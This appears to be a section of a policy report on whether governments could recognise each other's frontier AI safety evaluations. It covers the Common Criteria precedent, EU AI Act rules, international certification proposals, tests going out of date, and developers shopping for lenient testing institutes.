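Without a shared profile, each maker writes its own security claims, so two firewalls with the same level may have passed quite different tests. The members addressed this problem in a vision statement they agreed in Paris in 2012. They wanted evaluations to be comparable, repeatable and affordable, and thought recognition should rest on a common level that shared profiles could achieve, according to the statement's Japanese version, the CCRA Management Committee's *ビジョンステートメント*.

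Governments also kept an exception for national security. A member can refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its own laws, which matters most for products that protect classified information. A smaller group of European governments accepts each other's certificates at higher levels under a separate agreement.

The arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, and more were due to sign in September 2026. Only some members issue certificates, and the rest accept them. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its cyber agency thought evaluating single products was becoming less relevant and saw little demand from developers. It still accepts certificates from other members. Certificates leave the main list after five years.

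An AI version of the Common Criteria could start with a shared profile for one kind of test, such as hacking. The profile would fix the tasks, the minimum elicitation effort, the number of attempts and the contents of the report. Institutes could accept one another's results under the profile and treat other results as information only. The Common Criteria users' forum (CCUF, 2026) listed AI among possible areas for new technical communities, the groups that write the profiles.

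Under the Common Criteria, a firewall's maker states what the product does, and evaluators check those claims against its design. This approach is hard to apply to frontier models because nobody can list everything a model might do, and evaluators can't determine its abilities from a design document. It suits safeguard tests better than tests for dangerous capabilities, because a developer can make a specific claim about safeguards, such as how long a skilled attacker would need to get past them.

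### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Office can use foreign test results, but EU law doesn't require it to accept them and has no procedure for using them in place of its own evaluation. Article 92 of the AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*) lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance, if the documents it demanded from the company aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel.

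A company could include a British test report in the documents it submits, if its agreement with UK AISI allows that, and the report might make an EU test unnecessary. A foreign warning could also prompt the AI Office to investigate a systemic risk, since the Office can investigate without an alert from the panel.

The detailed rules, in force since 10 August 2026, don't mention foreign institutes. They let the European Commission appoint independent experts to run evaluations on its behalf. UK AISI would be an awkward choice even if it were eligible, because the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The access agreements that gave the institute its experience would probably count against its independence. The company under investigation could also object.

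The Commission would have difficulty fining a company based on a secret foreign test result. The company can see the documents cited in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts normally get the full versions. The Commission can withhold documents only in exceptional circumstances. Secret results would be more useful in an emergency, since the Commission can temporarily block a model if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence of a violation looks sufficient at first sight.

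Article 78(5), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" under confidentiality arrangements. UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so a new arrangement would have to settle whether they qualify.

The Act provides for mutual recognition of official product checks on high-risk systems, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. Under *Article 39*, foreign bodies can carry out these checks if their country has an agreement with the EU, and *Recital 127* encourages the European Commission to pursue such agreements. These provisions don't cover the AI Office's evaluations of general-purpose models, though they could serve as a legal template.

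### Proposals for going further

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international organisation certify countries instead of models. The organisation would check whether each government enforces minimum standards on AI developers in its territory. Certified countries would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

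If each of the Network's ten members checked the competence of the other nine, they would need 90 assessments, while a central body would need only ten. Under the plan, nobody would have to certify that a model is safe, which evaluations cannot currently do, according to a UK AISI statement quoted by Scholefield and colleagues. But every member would inherit the central body's mistakes. The trade ban would also have little force against the United States, because most countries would suffer more from losing American AI than American companies would from losing those countries as customers.

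Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would certify national rules. Countries without certified rules couldn't import the most advanced chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades and assumes that computing power will remain the main driver of AI progress. The threat of losing chips is stronger than a general trade ban, but the United States controls much of the supply, so the plan depends on the country whose compliance matters most to the others.

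Qiao and colleagues propose a slower route. Institutes would first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". China is outside the Network, so the report matters partly because its leaders come from both Chinese institutions and Cambridge. In the report, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for a combined category of recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. The plan doesn't specify what evidence would justify moving from joint tests to recognition. A record of which planted skills the tests found, or of how closely results matched in repeated trials, could serve as that evidence.

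For now, China and the United States may not be able to safely go beyond the first step toward accepting each other's AI tests. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that shared protocols and research on ways to verify AI may suit cooperation between rivals. Tests related to weapons are riskier because they could reveal national security secrets, and a rival could plant a hidden weakness in jointly built software.

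Britain and Canada have a narrower plan, which the Cabinet Office announced in October, to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake" of good AI security practices. Recognising a practice, such as how a company protects its model weights, is easier than recognising a test result, because inspectors can check for it directly. Recognising practices would also make test results easier to trust later, much as the OECD's rules for laboratories help its members accept those laboratories' studies.

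### Tests that go out of date

A common objection is that AI develops too fast for governments to accept each other's tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, two newer models would come out during a 180-day review, the length of the Access Consortium's shared drug reviews.

If an institute shows that a model can break into a network, though, that finding stays true for as long as anyone can run the model. A result that shows no dangerous abilities becomes less reliable over time, because testers later find better ways to draw out what a model can do. An agreement could therefore give these results an expiry date, such as three months, and let findings of dangerous abilities stand until someone shows that the test was faulty.

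Updates to models need rules as well. Institutes could sort them the way aviation authorities sort changes to aircraft designs, and require a new test after new training, new tools or weaker safeguards. Deciding which changes require a new test would take work, since a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards. Governments would also have to decide who sorts the updates. In aviation, the exporting country's authority sorts the design changes.

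Accepting some of one another's work also gives institutes more time for tests that nobody has run, which matters when each has only a few days with a model.

### Shopping for the easiest institute

A stronger objection is that developers would go to the most lenient institute. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability that each of five institutes has a 30% chance of missing, independently of the others. If one clean report were enough for every market, a developer could try the institutes in turn and would have an 83% chance of getting one (1 − 0.7⁵). If every institute had to clear the model, the developer's chance would be 0.2%.

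Similar methods would reduce the problem but not solve it. If the five tests were copies of one another half the time, as in the earlier example, the developer's chance would still be about 57%.

The rules for testing matter more than the number of institutes. Governments could choose the tester themselves, by rota or by lot, and require the developer to register each test before it starts. They could also recognise each other's adverse findings as automatically as clean ones, so that a developer who failed in Paris couldn't present only a pass from Singapore. EU drug law limits the same problem by letting other countries object to the chosen country's assessment. Until testing becomes compulsory, however, a developer that dislikes strict institutes can more easily avoid testing altogether.

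### Dependence on the countries with developers

If governments accepted each other's tests, countries that have no major AI developers could end up relying on the United States, as they already do for access to unreleased models. A written agreement could improve their position if it gave them things they now lack, such as the right to see test reports, audit the tester and hear about serious findings by a fixed date.

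Under the Common Criteria, countries can accept certificates without issuing any, but they can choose among products certified by many governments. Frontier AI has few developers, and even fewer governments have early access to their models. If every country accepted CAISI's clean reports, a mistake by CAISI would spread as widely as the FAA's mistake about MCAS, and a second institute would be less likely to notice it.

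Importing countries could limit this risk by retesting a random sample of the results they accept, concentrating on local languages and locally important software. They could do this now for open-weight models, but for closed models the agreement would have to guarantee them access. The agreement would also have to let them reject a result and give their reasons, as the EU and the FDA can with inspection reports. If a country only reads other countries' reports and does no testing itself, it will soon have no staff able to use that right.
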